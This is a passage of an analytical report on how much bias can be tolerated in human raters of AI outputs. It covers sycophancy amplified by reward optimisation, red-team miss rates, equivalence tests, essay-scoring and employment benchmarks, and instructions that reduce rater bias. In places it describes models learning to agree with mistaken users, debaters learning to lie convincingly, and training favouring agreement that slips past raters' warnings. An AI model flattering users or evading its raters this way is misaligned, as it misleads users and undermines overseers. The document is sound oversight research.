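Even 80,000 labels would be too few in practice. If each rater gives 100 labels, and any two of them have a correlation of just 0.01, the programme needs almost twice as many. The test pairs would also have to be nearly perfect. If some of the wording favoured one side by half a point, that flaw would exceed the tolerance, and collecting more labels would not reveal it.

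A test of ordinary size therefore reveals little about a model trained under strong pressure. If 2,000 labels split exactly evenly between agreeing and correcting answers, the 95% interval still includes a tilt of 2.2 points toward agreeing, which at a pressure of 10 would raise the model's agreement from 30% to about 51%.

The acceptable bias also depends on the model's starting rate of sycophancy. If the model begins by agreeing with mistaken users 1% of the time and the developer will accept 4%, the odds can quadruple. Even at a pressure of 10, raters can then choose the agreeing answer up to 53.5% of the time and stay within that limit. But a developer who would object to four times as much sycophancy should state the limit as a ratio instead of in percentage points.

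Biases can also combine. Suppose raters favour agreement by 0.10 and, separately, flattery by 0.08. Each bias is below 0.139, but they add up to 0.18 if the agreeing answers also flatter the user and the corrections don't. The programme should apply the tolerance to the total difference between the kinds of answer the model actually writes.

### What the conversion assumes

The formula assumes the same ideal case as the theory: raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model matches those choices exactly, training reaches its optimum, and the gap in scores between any agreeing answer and any correcting answer is the same.

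The pressure must be in the same units as the scores. A penalty weight of 0.1 means a pressure of 10 only if the developer uses the reward model's scores unchanged. If the developer halves every score before training, the effective pressure on the original scores is 5. Developers often rescale scores, so whoever sets the tolerance needs to know the scaling as well as the penalty.

The worked example also assumes that the starting rate of 30% applies to every prompt. A model might instead never agree on half the prompts and agree 60% of the time on the rest. With the same gap on every prompt, the average would then rise to 31.6% instead of 33%. If the gap is constant and favours agreement, variation between prompts always reduces the rise, so the formula overestimates it. The formula can underestimate the rise if raters favour agreement most on the prompts where the model is undecided.

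### Checking the reward model and the trained model

Under strong optimisation, the programme has to check the limit on the reward model or the trained model as well as on the raters. A more general formula, which follows from the results of Shapira and colleagues, does not need the assumption of a constant gap. For each prompt:

new odds of agreement = old odds × (average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of correcting answers)

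Here r is an answer's score. The programme draws answers from the starting model, sorts them into agreeing and correcting, and has the reward model score them. In the worked example, the ratio of the two averages should be no more than 1.149. At a pressure of 1, a few dozen answers of each kind on several hundred prompts should give a useful estimate. The programme can do this before paying for the last stage of training, and it needs people only to check the sorting.

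This calculation becomes unreliable at a pressure of 10, because an answer that scores 1 higher than another counts about 22,000 times as much in the average. A handful of answers then determine the result, and a sample could easily miss them.

The trained model is easier to check. The programme asks it questions in which the user is wrong and counts how often it agrees. If it agrees about 30% of the time, one answer to each of about 900 different questions gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points. If the starting rate is also an estimate, the programme needs about 1,800 answers from each model to measure the difference that precisely. Even so, this is far cheaper than collecting 80,000 labels. A developer that uses best-of-N sampling can run the same check on the answers the reward model selects and skip the conversion.

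However, this check comes late, and a rise in agreement does not show whether the raters, the reward model or something else in training caused it. A rater test with 2,000 labels is still worthwhile because it can detect a large bias while the instructions are easy to change. It can't show that a model trained under strong pressure will stay within the limit.

### Deciding whether a model is safe to release

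For a release decision, the main harm is that raters miss successful attacks and the developer releases an unsafe model. The tolerance should therefore be a limit on the miss rate. Suppose a developer wants to release only models on which at most 2% of attacks succeed, and uses a stricter cut-off of 1.5% for the rate that raters report. If raters miss a quarter of successful attacks and raise no false alarms, a model with a true rate of 2% will have a reported rate of 1.5%. The general formula is:

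largest miss rate = 1 − (cut-off for the reported rate / limit on the true rate)

Lowering the cut-off to 1% would allow raters to miss half the successful attacks. A developer can therefore make up for weak raters with a stricter cut-off, though this will hold back some models that are safe enough. The stricter cut-off works only while the miss rate stays the same. If a new version begins its harmful replies with a warning, and raters trust warnings, they may miss far more attacks than they did in the test.

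An overall limit can also hide a complete failure on one kind of harm. Raters could meet a 25% limit on missed harmful transcripts while missing every transcript about self-harm, if those made up a quarter of the harmful transcripts and the raters caught everything else. The programme should set a limit for each kind of harm that matters to the decision. For harms so severe that one success would stop a release, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, it makes more sense to have experts read every relevant transcript.

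False alarms need their own limit, based on the extra reviews and delayed releases they cause. The programme should not rely on false alarms to offset misses.

### Showing that a bias is small enough

A small test will rarely detect a bias, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that raters are unbiased, though programmes often treat it as reassuring. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of 50 labels, the 95% interval runs from 46% to 74%, so the result does not differ significantly from an even split.

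Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The programme assumes the bias is unacceptable and rejects that assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the tolerance. The table applies this test to the worked example at a pressure of 1, with a tolerance from 46.5% to 53.5%.

| Labels | Agreeing answer chosen | 95% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
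| 200 | 53% | 46.1% to 59.9% | No | Unresolved |
| 2,000 | 51% | 48.8% to 53.2% | No | Acceptable |
| 10,000 | 52% | 51.0% to 53.0% | Yes | Acceptable |
| 2,000 | 56% | 53.8% to 58.2% | Yes | Unacceptable |

The test with 10,000 labels found a real bias that is small enough to accept. The test with 200 labels found no significant bias, but raters could still be choosing the agreeing answer almost 60% of the time, so the programme should collect more labels rather than approve the instructions.

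Many statisticians use a 90% interval for this purpose, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. A 95% interval is stricter and needs more labels. Either is defensible if the programme chooses it in advance.

Equivalence tests need more labels than the earlier table gives. With 800 labels at a pressure of 1, raters would pass only if their choices split almost exactly evenly. To give unbiased raters an 80% chance of passing, the programme needs about 2,200 labels at a pressure of 1 and about 217,000 at a pressure of 10. If the raters' true tilt is half the tolerance, it needs about 6,500 at a pressure of 1. A programme that expects some bias to remain should plan for this larger number, or it may reject instructions that are good enough.

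The tolerance has a lower limit because raters can overcorrect. If raters choose the agreeing answer only 40% of the time in a stance-reversal test, they are marking answers down for matching the user's view, even when the user is right. The upper and lower limits can be at different distances from 50% if one error does more harm than the other.

For a miss rate, only the upper end of the 95% interval has to be below the limit. Suppose the limit is 25% and raters miss 20 of 100 harmful transcripts. The interval runs from about 13% to 29%, so the programme has not shown that its raters are good enough, even though 20% is below the limit. If they had missed 15, the interval would run from about 9% to 23%, and they would pass.

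### Limits from essay scoring, testing and employment

No AI developer or regulator appears to publish a numerical limit for bias in the people who rate AI outputs. Educational testing and employment law have such limits for related problems, but only for uses in which nobody trains a model on the results.

The closest case is automated essay scoring, where a program assigns the marks that a human examiner would give. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed guidelines for programs that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. All three worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation. A later ETS memorandum by Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restates their limits and describes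 them as widely used:

- Agreement between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70, measured either as a correlation or as quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.
- This agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The standardised mean difference should be less than 0.15. This is the gap between the average automated and human scores, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores.

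The rationale for the 0.70 limit is that 0.70 squared is 0.49, so about half the variance in scores comes from the scoring model and the rest from error. Researchers still use the limit for newer systems. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), for example, applies it to essays scored by language models. The limit applies to disagreement of every kind, but not to shared bias.

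The limit on the mean difference is more relevant. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) interprets the mean difference as a standardised relative bias, and as a measure of bias against a demographic group if the data include enough of its members. A programme could use it to compare raters' scores with gold scores, or to compare scores for confident answers with scores for hesitant answers of the same quality.

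A tolerance of 0.15 standard deviations is too lenient for training under strong pressure. Suppose raters score two equally good answers independently, with normally distributed errors of the same size, and a bias raises one answer's score by 0.15 standard deviations. That answer will win about 54% of comparisons. If it is the agreeing answer, the model's agreement rises from 30% to 34% at a pressure of 1, but to 70% at a pressure of 10, using the earlier conversion.

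A limit on averages is also unsafe for release decisions. Suppose red-team scores have a standard deviation of 1, and raters give one transcript in 25 a 0 instead of a 3. The average falls by 0.12, which is within the limit, but the raters have missed successful attacks in 4% of all transcripts.

The three essay-scoring limits also use human scores as the standard, so an automated system that copied its human raters' bias perfectly would meet all of them. Testing the human raters themselves requires comparing their ratings with gold ratings.

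The most useful thing to borrow from Casabianca and colleagues is their method. They wanted to set a limit for a newer measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, which had no accepted limit because little research linked its value to students' results. The measure compares a program's error in predicting the average mark human raters would give with the error from giving every response the same average score. They took one writing question from an English test and made its automated scores worse by adding noise, changing the spread of the scores and multiplying their average bias by up to 30. They then recalculated the final test scores. Their proposed guidelines depend on the test's length and stakes.

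A rating programme could do the same by adding a known bias to a copy of its labels, training a small reward model on the copy and measuring how much its scores or a model's behaviour changed. This would replace some of the conversion's assumptions with a measurement, though the result might not hold for a larger model.

A summary of accuracy can easily hide bias. Shifting every score by 0.15 standard deviations of the human true scores lowers the proportional reduction in mean squared error by only 0.15² = 0.0225, on a scale whose maximum is 1. Other measures can miss different faults. On one question in the study, the weighted kappa was 0.86 and the mean difference was 0.01, but the proportional reduction was just 0.25, which indicates poor prediction.

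ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* recommends that human examiners pass a qualifying test at an accuracy level set in advance, and that programmes monitor them more closely when the scores have higher stakes. Programmes that rate AI outputs can do the same with gold items. A qualifying test will detect a bias only if it includes items on which that bias would lead raters to the wrong answer.

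Educational testers also look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. A common method compares the groups' odds of success among people with similar total scores. It produces a log-odds ratio, the same unit as a rater's tilt, and is a good model for comparing how groups of raters treat responses of equal quality. But a cut-off for one test question is not a suitable tolerance for a whole set of labels, because testers can remove a faulty question, whereas a bias shared by most raters affects comparisons throughout the dataset. Also, if every question in a test disadvantages the same group, that group's total scores fall too, so matching people on those scores can hide the problem. Matching responses on a biased measure of quality would have the same effect.

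The four-fifths rule in US employment law applies to hiring, promotion and similar decisions. Under Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of men who apply and 35% of women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which would normally count as evidence of adverse impact.

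The agencies may count a difference smaller than the rule's threshold if it is statistically and practically significant, and may not count a larger one if the numbers are too small to be reliable. In that case, they may consider evidence from a longer period. According to Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*, the commission extended the rule to AI hiring tools in 2023 but warned that a tool that met it might still be unlawful. That guidance concerned whom the tools select, not the people who rate AI outputs.

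The rule may soon lose its official standing. On 16 October 2026, the commission submitted for review a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines and is expected to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Those parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. Employers could still face claims under the underlying civil rights law.

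The 80% rule would be a poor tolerance for raters, whatever its legal future. If raters catch 80% of harmful transcripts about one group and 64% about another, the ratio is exactly four-fifths, but they miss 20% of the harmful transcripts about the first group and 36% about the second. In paired choices, raters would also meet the rule if they picked the correcting answer four times for every five times they picked the agreeing one. Under the same conversion, that tilt would raise the model's agreement from 30% to 80% at a pressure of 10.

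Under the guidelines, when two selection procedures serve the employer's purpose and are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact, regardless of any numerical threshold. The guidelines also call for a validity study to include a search for such alternatives. A rating programme could adopt the same principle and replace its instructions if another set is just as accurate and leaves less bias, even when the current set keeps bias within the tolerance.

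## Choosing what to compare rater instructions with

Suppose raters in a stance-reversal test choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time under the current instructions and 53% of the time under new ones. The new instructions halve the bias compared with the baseline, the rating process the programme would otherwise use. They still fail if the standard is perfect neutrality, because perfectly neutral raters would split evenly.

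### The argument for a realistic baseline

The argument for judging instructions against a baseline starts from the premise that nobody can observe a neutral rating on a contested question. If raters call an answer about gun control slightly left-leaning, we have no measurement of its true slant to check their rating against. Researchers often test models' politics with questionnaires, but Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that none of these researchers argue that a questionnaire's zero point or average public opinion is neutral.

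This premise does not apply to the flu question, which a doctor can settle. Even where nobody knows the right verdict, people may agree on what should not affect it. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of an experiment in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded White or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved one, but most people would agree that the name should not count. Without knowing the neutral rating, a programme can therefore measure the bias from one source, but not the total bias from all sources.

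The argument also assumes that no known human process is free of bias. Irving and Askell, who both worked at OpenAI, expect people to give wrong answers because of cognitive and ethical biases, lack of expertise and limited ability to reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors even in procedures designed to help people check models more capable than they are. Nobody can prove that an unbiased process is impossible, but a programme that waits for one may never get it.

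The programme can choose only among the instructions it has. If it rejects the new ones because they leave some bias, its raters will continue using the old ones, which may leave more. The choice should therefore depend on the difference in bias between the two.

Comparing two sets of instructions also removes the need to know the neutral rating. If that rating is T, and instructions A and B add biases a and b, the average ratings are T + a and T + b. The difference is b − a, whatever T is, but it does not show which set is less biased. If the average slant score is 5 points lower under B, B may have removed 5 points of bias or added 5. The programme still needs a test with a known unbiased result, such as stance reversal or gold items.

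### Whether neutrality can be the standard

The US government requires the language models it buys to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", under an executive order implemented by the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Agencies must write the requirement into new contracts, and the Department of Energy (2026) has issued its own notice about it. The rule applies to models, not raters, but a developer that wants to comply will probably need people to judge whether answers are neutral.

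The standard is less absolute in practice. Agencies must request documents such as the developer's usage policy and a description of the model. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, for example on pairs of political prompts. The Office of Management and Budget sets no numerical limit, so each agency has to decide how much bias a "neutral" model can have.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no model could fully meet such a standard. Moderate views are a political position too, and declining to take a side implicitly favors whichever side is stronger. Even a commitment to neutrality affirms particular values, such as tolerance. They still think neutrality is worth approximating, and borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that it can be a matter of degree. A model could refuse a political question, present all reasonable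 views or label its own bias, but each option has drawbacks. Refusing can frustrate users, and presenting opposing views equally can make a poorly supported claim look credible.

The two positions conflict less if "neutral" means something different in each. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, argued that all three could not hold at once, and considered neutrality of effect impossible. The federal ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgements is closest to neutrality of aim, so a developer could comply with it and still produce a model that helps one side. The ban would also be hard to enforce because, as Fisher and colleagues note, outsiders can't fully know a decision-maker's intent.

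Stray and colleagues offer a definition of neutrality that a programme can test. They call a response neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it equally and no other response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Suppose supporters and opponents of a policy both give answer X an approval score of 70%. Supporters give answer Y 85% and opponents give it 50%, while both sides give answer Z 40%. X is the neutral answer, because Y favours supporters and Z, though balanced, is less popular with both sides.

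The researchers asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side did best, with an average approval gap between the sides of less than 5 percentage points. They were also almost as popular as answers that took the participant's own side, scoring less than 10% lower.

This is good evidence that people who disagree about an issue can often agree on what a fair answer looks like. But both sides may approve of an answer that contains an error, so the researchers limited the study to questions of values. In practice, their test can also only find the most neutral of the answers they wrote. A programme that adopted this definition could check whether the answers its raters call neutral are the ones both sides approve of, but it would still have to defend the definition to people who prefer another.

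### Judges who are good enough

Irving and Askell, whose paper inspired the UK AISI research problems described earlier, developed their view of human judges while studying debate, a proposed way to train AI systems on questions people can't easily answer. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The method works only if the judge usually finds the honest argument most convincing.

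A biased judge may still reach the right verdict if an honest debater can point out the bias and the judge is willing to adjust. But if the judge likes hearing the bias confirmed, the debaters will learn to confirm it, and the result may be worse than the judge's unaided opinion. Irving and Askell therefore conjecture that debate improves on the judgement of people above some threshold of ability and amplifies the errors of people below it.

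They describe this as an intuition. The range of abilities between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many. They also don't know which side of the threshold people are on.

Majority voting, for example, has a threshold: the same improvement in raters' accuracy helps far more when it crosses 50%. With 1,001 independent raters, raising each person's accuracy from 44% to 48% takes the majority from almost never right to right about 10% of the time. Raising it from 48% to 52% takes the majority from 10% to 90%.

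Irving and Askell also argue that relative results may be enough. They doubt that a finding such as "this form of debate leads to the truth with 90% confidence" would still hold for much more capable AI systems. A finding that one form is reliably better than another may be more likely to hold, and developers could use it to choose between them. One plausible reason is that harder questions could lower accuracy under both forms by similar amounts, without changing which is better.

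In one of the researchers' informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. In the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge, including others who only read the transcript, identified the honest debater. This suggests that letting judges ask questions helps, but two debates are far too few to establish it, and the researchers did not present the transcripts as data.

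If oversight has a threshold, knowing that one set of instructions is better than another does not show that either is good enough. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a later post on debate, tries to address this with a procedure that tolerates errors in a fraction ε of human judgements. A commenter asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment for questions with no known answers. Comparing sets of instructions with each other avoids that problem when choosing between them, but it can't show that the error rate is below ε.

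### Six possible baselines

A programme that wants to know whether its instructions help has at least six possible baselines.

| Baseline | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| Current instructions | Whether to switch |
| The bare question, such as "Which response is better?" | Whether the instructions help at all |
| The question and one line asking raters to be fair | Whether detailed instructions are worth their cost |
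| Current instructions with equal extra time | Whether the new content helps or raters just need to slow down |
| An expert panel | How far raters are from the best available human judgement |
| An AI judge | Whether human raters are the better choice for this task |

The current instructions are the essential baseline because raters will use them if nothing changes. But you can't tell from this comparison why the new instructions work. Suppose they include a checklist that adds 40 seconds to each judgement. If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time under the current instructions, 54% with an extra 40 seconds but no checklist, and 53% with the checklist, the extra time accounts for two of the three points. The programme could get most of the benefit by making raters wait before they submit an answer.

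Comparing long instructions with the bare question can show that the instructions have little effect. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), language models rated encyclopedia articles for neutrality, with an eight-part definition in the prompt. When researchers repeated 200 assessments per model without the definition, 86.25% of the ratings stayed exactly the same and 95.8% did not switch between positive and negative. The definition may have mattered little because the models already knew Wikipedia's similar policy, which people may know less well. Some of the changes could also be random, since language models often give different ratings when asked twice.

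A one-line request for fairness is a tougher baseline than the bare question and adds almost no work. If a page of instructions works no better than that line, raters' time is better spent rating more items. The next section covers how well such requests work.

Experts are useful for questions that depend on specialist knowledge, but they disagree too. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians judge whether AI answers to medical questions were correct. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.61, even though they saw a reference answer. The physicians did not discuss the answers or calibrate their judgments together, and doing so might have raised agreement. A programme should compare its raters with the verdict of a panel rather than with one expert, because that expert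 may be wrong.

AI judges are cheap and can come close to expert agreement. In the same study, the best model had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for an individual physician against the others. However, four of the five models that had also written answers rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did. The physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult, but seven of the nine AI judges almost never abstained. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), other AI judges rated a standard conversation test three times and often contradicted their earlier ratings. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1. AI judges therefore need the same tests for bias and consistency as human raters.

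With so many options, a programme could choose a weak baseline to make its new instructions look better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter, although its instructions were for models, not raters. People compared chatbot answers that used personal details about them with answers that did not. They preferred the personalised answer 34.6% of the time when researchers told the chatbot to use the details whenever possible, and 43.3% of the time when researchers told it to use them only if they would meaningfully improve the answer. With the more cautious instruction, people preferred the answer without personal details 40.6% of the time, so that instruction did almost 9 points better than the first but less than 3 points better than not personalising at all.

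The remedy is to name the baselines before collecting any ratings and to include the strongest inexpensive alternative. For most programmes, that is the current instructions, with raters given the same extra time as those using the new instructions.

### Two realistic ceilings

Besides a baseline, the programme needs to know how much improvement is possible. Raters' own inconsistency limits how often they can agree with any fixed standard. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed research on language data and found that studies rarely report how often people give the same item the same label again. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, similarly object that most such research treats labels as stable, although people's judgements rarely are.

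In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes were probably from a preference to a tie, rather than to the opposite preference. With so few judgements, the 95% interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 79%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the same people making several judgements.

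A repeat rate of 68% does not limit accuracy to 68%. Suppose each rater has a settled view of every pair, but on any occasion reports it with probability q and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The rater repeats a choice by reporting the settled view twice or the opposite twice:

repeat rate = q² + (1 − q)²

A repeat rate of 68% gives q = 80%, so a single label will be correct 80% of the time if the settled view is always correct. If raters are instead certain about 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest, the repeat rate is still 68%, but a single label can be correct at most 68% of the time. The ceiling for a single label is therefore between 68% and 80%, assuming that lapses on the two occasions are independent. Raters who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are.

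Repeat rates also depend on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated 24 of the pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating for 16 pairs on overall similarity, 18 on form and 19 on meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. By contrast, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. A programme should measure the ceiling on its own items. Clearer instructions might raise that ceiling by making raters more consistent.

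The other ceiling is how often well-trained raters match experts. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had a trained in-house team rate AI answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. A more experienced team provided gold ratings for a random 210 of the answers. The trained raters matched the gold ratings on 91% of items on average, and on more than 84% for every quality.

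That figure probably overstates how well the raters could spot faults. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28. As Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge, this happens when most answers get the same rating. A rater can then often match the experts without noticing any faults.

Agreement was lower in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), where raters said whether one response was better than, worse than or equal to another. Highly trained raters and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70% of items. They chose opposite winners on only 4.5%, so in most of their disagreements one group picked a winner and the other called a tie.

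A realistic ceiling makes a gain easier to interpret. Suppose the ceiling is 91% and new instructions raise agreement with experts from 82% to 87%. This closes about a quarter of the gap to perfect agreement but more than half of the gap to the ceiling. If raters are already at 90%, rewriting their instructions again is unlikely to help much, and collecting more labels per item might help more.

These ceilings apply only to agreement. Raters who contradict themselves on a third of items could still split evenly in a stance-reversal test, so a low repeat rate does not justify a large tilt towards the agreeing answer. Perfectly consistent raters could also favour that answer every time.

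### Better than the baseline, but still not good enough

Instructions that improve on a bad baseline may still not be good enough. If raters miss 60% of harmful transcripts under the current instructions and 45% under the new ones, the programme should prefer the new ones, but it would be reckless to release a model because those raters found little harm. The programme should use the comparison to choose between instructions, then use the tolerance, set as described in the previous section, to decide whether to rely on the ratings at all.

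Not relying on raters' judgments is also a realistic alternative, though it is easy to forget when choosing between instructions. Irving and Askell call giving up "our most powerful intervention", meaning that if people can't judge some kinds of question well, developers can stop AI systems from pretending to answer them. A programme could likewise send such questions to experts or leave them out of training.

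Optimisation makes this more important. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time before training, and the new instructions lead raters to choose the agreeing answer 53% of the time instead of 56%. Under the simplified formula used earlier, this lowers the trained model's agreement from 35% to 33% at an optimisation pressure of 1, and from 83% to 59% at a pressure of 10. The new instructions help far more under strong pressure, but the model still agrees with most mistaken users.

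The gain could also disappear once a model is trained on the ratings. Suppose the new instructions work because they warn raters about phrases such as "you're absolutely right". Training may then favour answers that agree with the user without using those phrases, and raters who rely on the warning will miss them. Irving and Askell raise a similar problem with debate. An experiment with randomly chosen debaters might find that honesty wins, even though more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. They therefore want to test judges against debaters who have trained to win, but concede that this is expensive and that a better strategy for lying might still exist.

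A rating programme can run a version of this test without full training. It trains a small reward model for each set of instructions, using labels collected under those instructions. Each model then picks the highest-scoring of many answers, and experts check the selected answers for errors. If the new instructions lead to fewer errors among ordinary answers but not among the selected ones, their advantage has disappeared under even mild optimisation, and full training is unlikely to restore it.

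## What instructions against bias have been shown to do

Researchers have tested several kinds of instruction against bias, mostly on people judging research findings, tweets, restaurant reviews or routes through a simple game, and rarely on people choosing between chatbot answers. In the one study here whose raters scored chatbot answers, everyone used the same instructions. The evidence therefore helps a programme decide which instructions to try, but not predict how many points of bias they would remove from its own labels.

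### Asking raters to be fair, or to consider the opposite

The easiest instruction to give raters is to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This gives them a goal but no method for reaching it, and raters who don't notice their bias will believe they are already being fair. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared this request with a more concrete instruction to consider possibilities that contradict one's current view.

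The researchers ran two experiments, one on biased assimilation (the tendency to judge new evidence on a social issue more favourably when it supports one's own side) and one on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being asked to be fair did. The researchers prompted people to consider the opposite either with explicit instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice.

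This result is unlikely to come from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted, because the request for fairness made those wishes more obvious yet worked less well. Lord and colleagues' explanation is that people fail to think of alternatives to what they currently believe. If so, prompting people to think of an alternative should help more than reminding them to be fair.

For the flu pair, the instruction could be "Suppose the user had said the opposite. Would you still choose this answer?" This asks raters to do the stance-reversal test in their heads. The programme could also change the materials, for example by showing raters a short argument for each answer before they choose.

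It is uncertain how well considering the opposite would work on preference labels. The participants in 1984 had their own views or impressions of what they were judging, whereas a rater may have no opinion about antibiotics and simply like the warmer answer. A rater who knows no pharmacology can also consider the opposite carefully and still not know which answer is true.

### Warnings, and guesses about other raters

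Another approach is to name a specific bias and ask raters to watch for it. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019), in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, studied this with crowdworkers who judged whether statements were neutral or opinionated. Workers were more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it.

*LimitBias!*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a way to measure this bias. Workers first read definitions of biased and neutral wording, with several examples of each. They then labelled statements on ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, with two statements on each side of every topic. They gave their own opinions only afterwards. If the statements on both sides are equally loaded, an unbiased worker will call each side's statements neutral equally often. Because workers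 have definitions and examples from the start, the design tests whether their opinions still affect their labels when the criteria are fairly clear.

The 2019 study tried two changes to the instructions. One made workers aware of their own biases before they answered, and the other asked them to predict the label that most other workers would choose (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*). According to *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024), both can reduce bias from strong opinions.

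Asking raters to predict other people's choices plausibly helps because it separates the label from the rater's own opinion. It suits biases that differ from person to person, such as political ones, but is a poor remedy for a bias that most raters share or believe most others have. For example, if a rater knows that antibiotics don't cure flu but expects other people to choose the reassuring answer, following the instruction would mean giving the wrong label.

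Sumita and colleagues found that an instruction meant to reduce bias can increase it. They gave the same two instructions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, older language models from OpenAI, which compared pairs of answers. To test for the bandwagon effect, a tendency to follow the majority, the researchers told the models that most people preferred one answer, then that most people preferred the other. GPT-3.5 followed the claimed majority both times in 52% of pairs. When the researchers asked it to answer as most people would, that rose to 96%, which is unsurprising because they had just told it what most people thought. Asking the model for its reasons instead lowered the figure to 37%.

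The prediction instruction did not change GPT-3.5's preference for longer answers. The researchers report that warnings reduced the models' biases, but each warning named the bias under test, and people running a rating programme can warn raters only about biases they already suspect. The experiment involved no people, and the researchers note that the poor results for prediction differ from those with crowdworkers. The experiment is still a good reason not to show raters each other's votes while asking them to predict the majority.

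### Telling raters about the context of a text

Some raters misjudge a text because they don't know how its author normally speaks. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets were correlated with features of African American English. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so at least part of the problem lay in how annotators had judged them.

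Raters can label fewer tweets "offensive" without labelling them more accurately. Suppose a programme has 200 tweets in this dialect, and a panel that knows the dialect well has judged 40 of them offensive. The table shows two ways a note about dialect could change raters' verdicts.

| | Offensive tweets flagged, of 40 | Harmless tweets flagged, of 160 | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 36 | 48 | 84 |
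| Note helps raters understand the tweets | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Note makes raters lenient | 26 | 26 | 52 |

The number of flagged tweets falls by the same amount whether the note helps raters understand the tweets or only makes them lenient, so counting flagged tweets alone can't show which happened. If the note helps raters understand the tweets, they make far fewer false alarms and miss no more offensive tweets. If it only makes them lenient, they miss 14 offensive tweets instead of four.

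A note is also unlikely to work equally well on all raters. *Harm Is Behavioural* describes a later study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A note about dialect may help someone who misunderstood a phrase, but it seems less likely to change the rating of someone hostile to the speaker.

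Context can distort judgement too. Joseph, Friedland and colleagues found that when people label the political stance of Twitter posts, too little context can make the labels noisy and uncertain, while too strong a context may outweigh other signals. For example, a rater who learns that the user in the flu conversation is a nurse might judge the tone of the answers better but also trust the user's mistake about antibiotics. The programme should give raters only the background they need for the question, and check whether it affects judgements that should not depend on it.

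### Scoring one criterion at a time

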